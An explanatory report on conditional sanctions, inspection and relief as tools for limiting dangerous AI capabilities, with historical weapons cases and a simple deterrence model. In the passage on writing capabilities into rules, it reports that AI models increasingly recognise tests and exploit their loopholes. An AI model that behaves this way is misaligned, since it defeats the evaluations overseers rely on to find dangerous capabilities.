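# Conditional sanctions and sanctions relief as a way to enforce limits on dangerous AI capabilities

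## What conditional sanctions are and whom they bind

A conditional sanction is a penalty or restriction that a government or international body ties to a stated rule, promising to lift it when the other side complies and threatening to restore it after a new breach. The United Nations sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme are the best-known example. The UN lifted them in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had cut its programme back to agreed limits. It restored them in September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported that Iran had broken its commitments.

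Governments developed conditional sanctions largely for wars and weapons programmes. Several proposals would extend them to artificial intelligence (AI), so that a state or company building a forbidden kind of AI system would lose trade, money or computer chips until it stopped. No publicly known agreement on AI works this way yet.

In the vocabulary of the field, the government or body that imposes a sanction is the sender, and the state, company or person it falls on is the target. A complete scheme has five parts:

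- A rule that the target can understand and obey. Iran had to stay under fixed limits on centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and on its stock of enriched uranium.
- A way of finding a breach. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. In Iran the task fell to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors try to preserve continuity of knowledge: an unbroken record of where controlled material or equipment has been.
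- A penalty, which for Iran ran from frozen assets to a ban on buying arms.
- A test for relief. Relief is the lifting or easing of a sanction, by waiver, licence, suspension or permanent termination. Iran passed its test when the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that it had taken the required steps, and that finding, as Arms Control Today's *Iran Nuclear Deal Implemented* (2016) recounts, set off the easing of sanctions.
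- A way of restoring the penalty. Iran's deal contained a snapback, a procedure agreed in advance that restores lifted sanctions without a new vote to impose them. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, describes it as a mechanism that no state could block.

Ordinary sanctions often have only some of these parts. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which keeps the main US list of people and firms whose assets are frozen, has a test for relief. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* for removal requests requires a listed party to show either that the listing had no basis at the time or that circumstances have since changed, for example because it has stopped the forbidden activity. A promise to reform is not enough. But the list has no snapback, so if a party relapses after removal, OFAC would have to list it again.

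The sender must also keep its promise of relief. Iran at first complied with the Iran deal, but it resumed prohibited work after the United States abandoned the deal in 2018.

### The instruments and who can impose them

Experts disagree on what counts as a sanction, and US law has no single definition, according to *Sanctions Primer*, a guide for the US Congress (Collins-Chase, 2023). Some analysts would exclude export controls, which are one of the most important tools for AI. But an export control works as a conditional sanction, whatever its legal name, when a government ties it to the target's conduct and would relax it if that conduct changed.

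| Instrument | Effect on the target | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | It cannot use or move money and property within the sender's reach | The UN Security Council, a single state, or a bloc such as the European Union (EU) |
| Trade or arms embargo | It cannot buy or sell certain goods, or weapons | The Security Council, a single state or a bloc |
| Export licence | It cannot receive a controlled item, or access to one, until the supplier's government gives permission | Usually a single state |
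| Company blacklist | Named firms face freezes or licence requirements that their competitors escape | The Security Council, a single state or a bloc |
| Secondary sanctions | Third parties stop dealing with it because they would face penalties themselves | A state whose market or currency others need, chiefly the United States |
| Loss of market access | It cannot sell, bank or raise money in the sender's market | Any state or bloc, though only a large market gives much leverage |

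The Security Council has the widest reach. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order measures short of armed force, and every member state must carry them out. According to the United Nations, a resolution needs at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. A committee of all fifteen members then oversees the measures, often with a panel of five to eight experts who report on how states apply them. Even a hint of Council action may bring the parties to a conflict into talks, according to UN News' *UN sanctions*.

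National governments put sanctions into practice. When the UN measures on Iran returned, Britain put 121 people and organisations back on its own sanctions list, according to the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). The EU restored both the UN measures and the nuclear sanctions it had earlier lifted itself, according to *Iran* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

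The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, are both permanent members of the UN Security Council and could veto any sanctions against themselves. A penalty on either country would therefore have to come from another state or bloc, or from a treaty with its own enforcement procedure.

The EU can impose sanctions without the UN, but only if its member governments agree unanimously. EU sanctions bind EU nationals, people in the EU and those who do business there, and member states investigate violations, according to the European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)*.

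In the United States, Congress has given the president broad powers to impose sanctions. The most used statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president regulate economic transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Three departments administer most sanctions. The State Department handles visas, arms sales and aid; the Treasury controls frozen assets and access to the dollar; and Commerce issues export licences.

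American sanctions mostly restrict what Americans may do, which makes them weak against a target that has little business with the United States. Secondary sanctions fill that gap by penalising third parties that deal with the target. Third parties such as foreign banks must then choose between doing business with the United States and doing business with the target. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that they almost always choose the United States. European banks stayed away from Iran after 2018 even though their own governments opposed the American policy. The EU's blocking statute is meant to shield European companies from such foreign rules, but CNAS judged it ineffective.

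The Commerce Department keeps its own blacklist, the Entity List, of foreign parties that suppliers may send controlled items to only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce office in charge of the list, gives the legal standard for adding a name as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Officials most often review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

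The Entity List contains no US persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), so an American AI developer cannot appear on it. The licence requirement still binds that developer as a supplier, because the supplier commits the violation if it ships without permission. Showing controlled source code or technology to a foreign employee of a listed company can count as an export, even inside the United States.

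Treasury sanctions already apply to AI services too. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that OFAC has no separate sanctions for AI and applies its existing rules to rented computing power and remote use of a model, as it does to any other service. Under the Russia programme, an American firm that sells a prohibited service to a distributor in a third country can still break the law if someone in Russia ultimately benefits.

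### What a sanction is for

In an interview, Thomas Biersteker, a political scientist who studies UN sanctions, separates three aims of sanctions (Biersteker, 2019, *Understanding Effectiveness of International Sanctions*). Coercion puts pressure on the target until it decides to drop a policy. Constraint makes the policy harder to carry out, whatever the target decides. Signalling means telling the target and everyone watching that the behaviour breaks a norm. Most public discussion assumes that senders want to change a target's mind, and official descriptions encourage that assumption. OFAC says its ultimate goal is to encourage changes in behaviour, and the European Commission insists that EU measures are "not punitive".

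Denial is the strictest form of constraint, in which the sender withholds an input so that the target cannot build the restricted technology at all. A sender might settle for constraint if it doesn't expect to negotiate with the target, as was the case with al-Qaida. The sanctions on that group aimed to keep it from moving money across borders.

One measure can serve all three aims, and Biersteker considers such mixtures common. Sinaiee (2025) reports in *UN sanctions on Iran officially reinstated* that the UN package that returned in September 2025 included an arms embargo, financial restrictions and prohibitions on nuclear and missile activity. Cutting off supplies for that activity is denial. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the decision sent "a clear message", which is signalling, and that Iran "must accept direct talks", which is coercion.

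Whether a sanction succeeds depends on whether it aims at coercion or denial. Coercion fails if the target carries on, however much the sanction damages its economy, while denial can succeed even if the target never changes its mind. A sender that wants to coerce needs to offer relief, because a target that expects the same punishment either way gains nothing by complying. A sender that wants to deny has strong reason to refuse relief, since it would restore the target's access to the missing input. Restrictions on AI chips can serve either purpose, and a government that wants both has to decide how much evidence of compliance would justify letting the target have the chips.

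### What a rule on AI might forbid

"Dangerous capability" has no settled legal meaning. Four candidates come up most often.

One dangerous capability is helping people develop biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, recounts that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Another is helping with offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other people's computer systems. The report cites company analyses showing that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in these attacks.

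In autonomous AI research, AI systems design and test their successors with little human help. Bengio and colleagues name it as one way progress could speed up dramatically before 2030. The danger is indirect, because faster progress would leave less time to notice and correct a mistake.

Superintelligence usually means a system that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The word gained a second, broader sense on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the definition that US law already had for AI, which is broad enough to cover a program that recommends films. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*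 noted that the order also called for a new legal definition to be proposed within 60 days. In American documents from late 2026, SI may therefore refer to AI in general, and anyone drafting a ban on "super intelligence" would need to specify which sense applies.

Each of these capabilities is hard to write into a rule because none is separate from the rest of the model. The knowledge of biology that could help someone make a pathogen also helps with vaccines, and the same general-purpose model contains both. Inspectors would have to test for the dangerous capability, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so inspectors could miss it.

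A rule can avoid some of this trouble by limiting something easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used to develop a model. This is an imperfect substitute because a growing share of improvement comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Two models whose initial training used the same amount of computation can therefore end up with quite different abilities.

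### How AI models are made and copied

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model text or other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model.

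Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the language models behind chatbots, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers get through such a quantity by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, in data centres that draw a great deal of power.

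The trained model is small by comparison. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 200 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary portable drive and can be sent over a gigabit internet connection in about half an hour. Running it also takes chips, but far fewer than training it did.

How far a model spreads depends first on what its developer releases. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, where customers can send questions and receive answers, and can cut off a customer at any time. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Thieves can also steal weights that a company meant to keep private.

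In distillation, a developer trains a model on a large number of answers from a stronger one, without needing access to the stronger model's weights. This can pass on part of the stronger model's skill with much less computation than the original took. Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, others can therefore still copy some of its model's abilities through the ordinary service it offers customers.

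The sanctions on Iran concerned things that inspectors could count. The main figures in the IAEA's 2016 report were 5,060 enriching centrifuges and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. A state that gives up such material has to work to get it back, whereas a developer that deletes a model under inspection may have another copy elsewhere. The central question is whether a method built around physical materials can enforce limits on software, or only on the chips and data centres that the software needs.

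## How the threat of sanctions and the promise of relief change a decision

A state under sanctions for building a forbidden weapon or AI system has three choices. It can refuse openly, keep the capability and bear the cost. It can comply honestly, giving the capability up in the hope of relief. Or it can cheat, by accepting the deal and carrying on in secret. In a simple model, its best choice depends on five quantities:

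- V is the value of the capability to the target.
- C is the cost of the sanctions to the target, in the same units.
- r is the chance that the sender delivers the promised relief and keeps it in place.
- d is the chance that inspectors detect cheating.
- f is the chance that inspectors wrongly judge an honest target to be in breach.

The model assumes the target cares only about the average outcome. A target caught cheating keeps the capability but receives no relief, and an honest target that inspectors wrongly accuse also receives no relief.

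Open refusal is then worth V − C. An honest target gives up V and bears the sanctions' cost C unless inspectors clear it (with chance 1 − f) and the sender keeps its word (with chance r), so honest compliance is worth −C + r(1 − f)C. A target that cheats keeps V, and it escapes the sanctions if inspectors miss the breach (with chance 1 − d) and the sender keeps its word. Cheating is therefore worth V − C + r(1 − d)C.

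Honest compliance is at least as good as cheating when

−C + r(1 − f)C ≥ V − C + r(1 − d)C.

The −C on each side cancels, and rearranging the rest gives

V ≤ r(d − f)C.

The right-hand side is what the target gains by being honest. An honest target gets relief with chance r(1 − f) and a cheat with chance r(1 − d), so honesty improves the odds by r(d − f). The same steps give the condition for preferring honest compliance to open refusal:

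V ≤ r(1 − f)C.

This limit is never lower than the limit for cheating, because d cannot exceed 1. A target whose V lies between the two limits would rather comply than refuse openly, but would rather cheat than do either. Cheating is never worse than open refusal in the model, because it adds a chance of relief and has no downside. Real governments do refuse openly, partly because pretending to comply has drawbacks that are not in the model, such as having to let inspectors into military sites.

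The numbers below are invented for illustration. They hold V at 30, r at 0.6 and f at 0.1.

| Choice | Value to the target | C = 100, d = 0.7 | C = 100, d = 0.3 | C = 250, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | V − C | −70 | −70 | −220 |
| Comply honestly | −C + r(1 − f)C | −46 | −46 | −115 |
| Cheat | V − C + r(1 − d)C | −52 | −28 | −115 |

When inspectors catch 70% of cheats, the limit on V is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.1) × 100 = 36. The target values the capability at 30, so it complies. If detection falls to 30%, the limit drops to 12 and the target cheats. The sender would have to raise the cost of the sanctions to 250 to bring the limit back to 30, and that would only make the target indifferent between complying and cheating. More reliable relief would not be enough, because with r at 1 and C at 100 the limit is only 20. If inspectors are as likely to accuse an honest target as a cheat,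 so that d equals f, no sanction of any size makes compliance the better choice for the target.

False accusations thus weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do. This result is standard in the economics of crime. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) starts from a model that matches this one when relief is certain, and shows that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does if people dislike risk. In the paper's laboratory experiments, participants decided whether to steal from one another under different error rates. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. Laboratory theft is weak evidence about governments, but the reasoning still applies to them, because a government that expects to be falsely accused anyway has less to lose by cheating.

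Senders can't set the detection rate d and the false-accusation rate f separately. If they demand stronger evidence before declaring a breach, they accuse fewer honest targets but also miss more cheats. Better inspection methods can improve both rates at once.

### Why a threat needs a promise to stop

In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only if it gives its target a choice. "One more step and I shoot" is useless unless the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. In the model, r represents this belief. If r is zero, both limits are zero, and the target keeps the capability however much the sanctions hurt.

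Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act or stop. Threatening a state that has not yet built a forbidden AI system is deterrence. Sanctioning a state until it shuts down an existing system is compellence. Promises are easier to believe in deterrence because the threatening state shows its good faith every day by leaving the other state alone. In compellence, the sanctioned state has to trust that the sanctions will end once it complies and that no new demand will follow.

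One of Schelling's examples is almost a pure conditional sanction. In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Harry Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Conditions were nearly ideal because the demand was specific, anyone could see whether the army had left the valley, and the United States had good reason to resume supplying an ally.

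Iraq in the 1990s had much less reason to trust the promise. The Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq could carry out 70% of their demands and be treated as if it had done nothing. He also saw no guarantee against another attack, whether Iraq complied or not (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021). The formal demands included disclosing weapons programmes, recognising the border with Kuwait and paying reparations, but Drezner, in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), notes an unstated wish to see Saddam Hussein removed from power. A ruler who believes that sanctions will last until he falls gains little by giving up weapons.

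Even a sincere sender may fail to deliver relief. It can repeal a ban on banking with the target, but it can't easily make banks return. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, points out in discussing Iran that banks tend to avoid countries they associate with corruption, money laundering or terrorist financing, even after governments sign a deal. A campaign to warn banks away from the target therefore raises C during the sanctions and lowers r after they are lifted.

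A sender's strength can have the same double effect. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes an assurance dilemma in which the actions that make a sender's threats more credible and severe also make its promise of restraint less believable. Suppose a sender raises C from 100 to 150, but its belligerence cuts r from 0.6 to 0.4. The product rC is 60 in both cases, so the extra pressure gains nothing.

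Cebul and colleagues tested the idea in a 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others read that the United States was. The story also varied in whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed for more.

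Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise of restraint less believable, though the effect on the promise was about half as large. Overall, it made respondents more willing to give in. A record of keeping the earlier deal made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and it cut willingness to resist by about 13%. The respondents were members of the public judging a military threat, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how a government would react to sanctions. Still, the experiment suggests that a sender can make its promises more believable without weakening its threats.

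### Why each side wants the other to move first

Even if both sides prefer a deal to continued sanctions, each would like the other to act first. If the target dismantles its programme first, it loses its main leverage, and the sender can keep the sanctions or add new demands. If the sender lifts the sanctions first, the target can take the money and keep the programme.

The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he shows that two states can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting, even when they understand each other's motives perfectly. This can happen simply because one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can stop it.

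The fear that the other side will exploit a concession is strongest when the concession itself makes that side more powerful. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin apparently thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the gain to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Sanctions relief raises a similar fear for whoever imposed the sanctions, because it can give the target the money or chips to resume the forbidden work.

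Splitting the exchange into small steps helps because neither side risks much at any one step. Fearon's reasoning implies that this isn't possible when even the smallest concession would sharply shift the balance of power. A state can hand over enriched uranium a little at a time, but surrendering a tenth of an AI model's weights is useless if the state keeps a copy of the whole file.

Schelling also concluded that when compliance means years of good behaviour, the sender needs either a pledge it can hold on to or a threat it can repeat. Frozen money released in instalments is such a pledge, and a snapback makes the threat repeatable.

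### Why some threats work before any sanction begins

A target that would rather concede than bear sanctions has good reason to concede as soon as it believes the threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore concludes that most successes should come before any sanction takes effect. Studies that count only imposed sanctions would miss these early successes and make coercion look less effective than it is.

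The promise may also be easier to keep before sanctions begin, because the sender has no law to repeal and no wary banks to reassure. If r fell from 0.9 to 0.6 when sanctions took effect, the limit in the example would fall from 54 to 36. A target with V at 45 would yield to a credible threat of sanctions but cheat once they were in place.

Nooruddin (2002) used data on past sanctions to model the decision to impose them and their success together, and found that the unmeasured factors that make imposition more likely also make success less likely. The cases where sanctions are imposed are therefore harder than average, which matters for judging how well sanctions have worked against weapons programmes.

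Drezner's earlier book explains why many of those hard cases involve enemies. States that expect frequent future conflict worry that any concession now will weaken them later, because it gives the other side an asset and makes them look easy to push around. Senders are therefore more eager to sanction adversaries than allies, and adversaries concede less. In the model, this fear adds to the target's loss from complying. If the target with V at 30 also expects to lose 10 in later disputes, its total loss from complying is 40, which is above the limit of 36.

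Drezner compares Iraq with Israel. The sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 cost it about half its pre-war national product, yet Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until it faced military force. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Israel agreed to a freeze the following year, though the penalty was much smaller. Two cases prove little, but they fit the prediction that a mild penalty from an ally can achieve more than a severe one from an enemy.

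The prediction is discouraging for AI because the governments most eager to sanction a rival's AI programme are likely to be the ones that rival trusts least to keep their promises.

### When the target thinks the capability is decisive

Even with perfect inspections and certain relief, a target will keep the capability if its value to the target, V, exceeds the full cost of the sanctions, C. Some people expect superintelligence to give its first owner a lasting advantage over every other state, and a government that shares this view might accept almost any economic loss to build it first.

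A decisive capability would also undermine the threat of later punishment. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't deter either of them, because the one who is shot won't be alive to retaliate. Likewise, the threat of restored sanctions won't deter a state that expects to be strong enough by then to have them removed. Detection therefore matters only if it comes early enough to stop the project, so d in the model should mean the chance of detection in time.

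*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It argues that states' inability to make binding promises contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one of them nears superintelligence. If so, a target might take sanctions as a sign that an attack is coming and speed up its AI development.

The objection is strong against coercion but much weaker against denial. If withholding chips slows a project by two years, the sender has two more years to negotiate or build defences. Delay can also reduce V, because an advantage is decisive only if the target gets it well before its rivals. Suppose winning the race would be worth 1,000. If delay cuts the target's chance of winning from 10% to 3%, the expected value of staying in falls from 100 to 30, which the sanctions in the example could again outweigh.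 However, the sender can't then offer the same chips as relief without giving up the time it gained.

V also depends on what the government fears. A government that thinks it might lose control of a superintelligent system has less to gain from building one. If it is building one mainly because it expects a rival to do so, a rule that binds both lowers V further. Fearon similarly argues that a rising power may benefit from limiting its own new strength if this removes a rival's reason to attack. But a government that dismisses the danger, or fears its rival more than the technology, won't accept this argument. Persuading governments that the danger is real may therefore do more than adding to the sanctions.

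Companies are easier to pressure than states. They need customers, banks and chips to survive, and governments can cut off all three. A loss that a large state could absorb might bankrupt a developer long before its technology became profitable. Some companies may still risk sanctions in the hope of dominating the market. Others may have a home government that replaces what they lose, and the sender's pressure then has to outweigh the value that government places on the capability.

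These replies leave one hard case, a powerful state that believes a decisive system is safe and close to being built. Sanctions relief is worth little to such a state, so a sender would have to rely on denial or on pressure other than sanctions.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a country as one decision-maker that bears the whole cost. Ordinary people usually suffer most, while Duck of Minerva's *Sanction Threats, Imposition, and Protest* notes that rulers and their supporters often profit from the black markets that sanctions create. C for a ruler can therefore be far smaller than the damage to the economy. Domestic politics can also help the sender. Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Shamir never agreed to the settlement freeze, but he lost the June 1992 election partly because of the dispute, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms.

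Pressure can backfire when a government is too proud to be seen giving in. A state that dismantles a weapon under sanctions is visibly giving in, while one that never builds the weapon can say it never wanted it. Schelling recalls that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island held by its ally Taiwan, yet felt unable to abandon it under Chinese pressure. He suggests that vague or private demands can be less embarrassing to comply with. But inspections need precise rules and often produce public findings, so a scheme that is easy to verify may be harder for a proud government to accept.

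Using a single figure for r also hides the problem of having several senders. Suppose relief is worth having only if every sender lifts its sanctions, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. With three senders, r is about 0.51 and the limit in the original example is about 31, so the target with V at 30 still complies. Adding a fourth sender cuts r to about 0.41 and the limit to about 25, so the target cheats unless the fourth sender's sanctions raise C enough to offset the lower r.

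Finally, everything in the model happens at once, whereas real sanctions can take years to hurt and inspectors may need months to confirm a breach. Schelling warned that a threat must fit the time that compliance takes. A sender can't usefully threaten to act next Thursday if the target can't comply until next month. Delays can also favour a target that is close to completing the capability, since it may finish before the sanctions do much harm.

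## What sanctions have done to weapons programmes

Estimates of how often sanctions succeeded over the past century range from about 5% to more than 50%, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a success. Few of the cases they counted concern weapons programmes, and the counts leave out states that gave up the idea of a weapon before anyone threatened sanctions.

### Why the success rates differ

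The most widely cited count of sanctions successes comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). It covers 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000, split into 204 observations because some episodes had several targets or goals. Each observation received two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An observation counted as a success if the product of its scores was 9 or more, which requires at least 3 on both. Seventy of the 204 observations, or 34%, were successes.

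A success in this sense can be small, since the team's score of 9 means that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the sender partly reached. The success rate was 51% for limited demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30% for weakening an opponent's military or forcing a major change of policy. Weapons programmes are hard to place in these categories. The team's 1990 edition gave nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a modest policy change, but a government that thinks its survival depends on a bomb is unlikely to consider that demand modest.

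Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition, which covered 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. Five cases met these criteria. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to force, including conquest, military threats and foreign-backed coups. He found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and judged three unclear. He also removed 30 entries from the data as duplicates, trade disputes or wartime measures, which left five successes in 85 cases, or 6%.

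One of the five concerned nuclear technology. In 1976 South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which can extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel, after the United States and Canada applied pressure. Pape called the causes "quite unclear" but credited sanctions because there was no firm evidence for another explanation. He rejected the claim that sanctions had worked against Taiwan, which kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop.

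The two sides disagree partly because they asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, so a case settled by force counts against them. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, and they consider them a necessary part of many campaigns that relied mainly on force. Kimberly Ann Elliott, a member of that team, responded to Pape in the journal *International Security*, where he replied with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape also excluded embargoes that only try to weaken an opponent, because their success does not depend on what the opponent decides. His 6% rate therefore applies only to coercion and does not show how well denial works.

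A single set of cases can also produce very different success rates. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender only threatened sanctions. For each of three definitions of success, the paper gives one rate that counts unfinished and unclear cases as failures and another that excludes them.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
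|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The outcome favours the sender more than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |

A negotiated settlement usually means that the sender also gave something up. That may be acceptable in a tariff dispute, but it is a poor result if it leaves half a bomb programme in place. Trade disputes make up 48% of the cases, so none of these figures shows how often sanctions succeed against weapons programmes. The data do support Drezner's prediction that many targets yield before sanctions begin, since 262 of the 576 successes under the broadest definition came at the threat stage.

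The sender's aim matters too. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars and officials, studied UN sanctions on particular people, firms or goods. *UN Targeted Sanctions Datasets 1991 2013* describes the group's data, which cover 63 episodes in 23 countries. The group judged the sanctions effective 22% of the time. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* reports a rate of 10% when the aim was to coerce the target, and 27% when it was to constrain the target or send a signal. Constraint is an easier test, because a target that carries on with more difficulty can still count as constrained.

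These percentages are based on small numbers of cases. Even if all 63 episodes aimed at coercion, 10% would be only about six successes, and judging three of those differently would halve the rate. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* reports that a preliminary analysis by the same group put overall effectiveness at 31%. At that time, *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* counted 56 episodes.

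Some of the higher success rates come from methods that do less to establish whether sanctions caused the outcome. The New York Times (2022), reporting on the Global Sanctions Database, said that senders had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals, and fully achieved about 35%. The researchers used official findings to check whether each goal had come about, which can happen for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Two of them also cautioned that any such count involves some subjective judgement.

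### The states that never started

None of these counts include governments that would like a nuclear weapon but drop the idea for fear of losing American trade and protection, because no sanction follows. Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave out such standing threats because the United States in effect threatens every country that might test a bomb, and counting them all would greatly exaggerate how well threats work.

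*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the most important successes of sanctions are hard to see because they are weapons programmes that states never started. In the 1970s the US Congress began writing penalties for nuclear proliferation into law, which made the threat credible and let leaders weigh the likely sanctions before starting a programme. States that relied heavily on the United States for trade or defence held back because they had the most to lose and, in Miller's account, were also more sensitive to the norms it promoted. The only governments that still went ahead were insulated and inward-looking, and sanctions could do little to them. Sanctions therefore usually failed once imposed, although the policy as a whole was working.

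A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Twenty states want a bomb, and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 14 of the dependent states. The other one misjudges the risk and starts a programme, as do the five independent states. The United States sanctions all six, and only the dependent state gives in. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in six, or 17%, even though the policy stopped 15 of the 20 states.

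Nicholas Miller of Brown University argues that once the threat of American sanctions is credible, states that depend on the United States are less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that sanctions on programmes already under way mostly fail. He tests both predictions using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. His results support both. He also notes that nearly a dozen states began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

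From case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes that a credible threat of sanctions can still stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Whether Taiwan counts as a success depends on when the outcome is judged. Pape counted the American pressure of 1976 as a failure because reprocessing continued, but Taiwan later gave up its weapons programme under further American pressure.

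Miller's critics mostly accept that sanctions mattered but question how much. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) contains four scholars' reviews of his later book on the subject. Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same decade, to restrict sales to would-be nuclear states. Some programmes may never have started because the equipment was harder to buy. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States against proliferation. Without Soviet cooperation, a state that lost American support might have got support from Moscow instead.

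States that depend on American protection have more to lose from sanctions, but they also have less need of their own bomb, so some of those that held back would probably have done so without any threat. If ten of the 14 states counted as deterred in the example would not have built a bomb anyway, the policy stopped five states out of ten rather than 15 out of 20, which is still much better than one in six.

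Miller's argument suggests that threatening sanctions over AI would work best on governments that have not yet started the forbidden work. The United States and China already have large AI industries, so a country threatening them with sanctions would face the harder task of stopping work already under way.

### Four weapons programmes compared

The success rates of sanctions show little about how a demand, an offer and an inspection work together. Iraq, Libya, South Africa and North Korea each gave up or froze a weapons programme for a time, under very different terms.

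| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Libya, 2003–2006 | South Africa, 1989–1993 | North Korea, 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Destroy chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and surrender nuclear weapons material | Give up nuclear and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles | End apartheid; separately, join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Freeze, and later dismantle, the reactors and plant that could supply plutonium |
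| Offer | An end to the ban on Iraqi oil exports | Relief in stages and informal security assurances | An end to isolation, with no specific price for the bombs | Fuel oil, two power reactors and eased sanctions |
| Checking | UN and IAEA inspectors, with a four-year gap | American and British teams removed equipment, and international inspectors checked the rest | IAEA inspectors audited the uranium after the bombs were gone | IAEA inspectors watched the freeze, but a full audit had to wait |
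| What followed | Iraq disarmed, but sanctions lasted until the 2003 invasion | Libya received relief, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler in 2011 | The country stayed free of nuclear weapons | The deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

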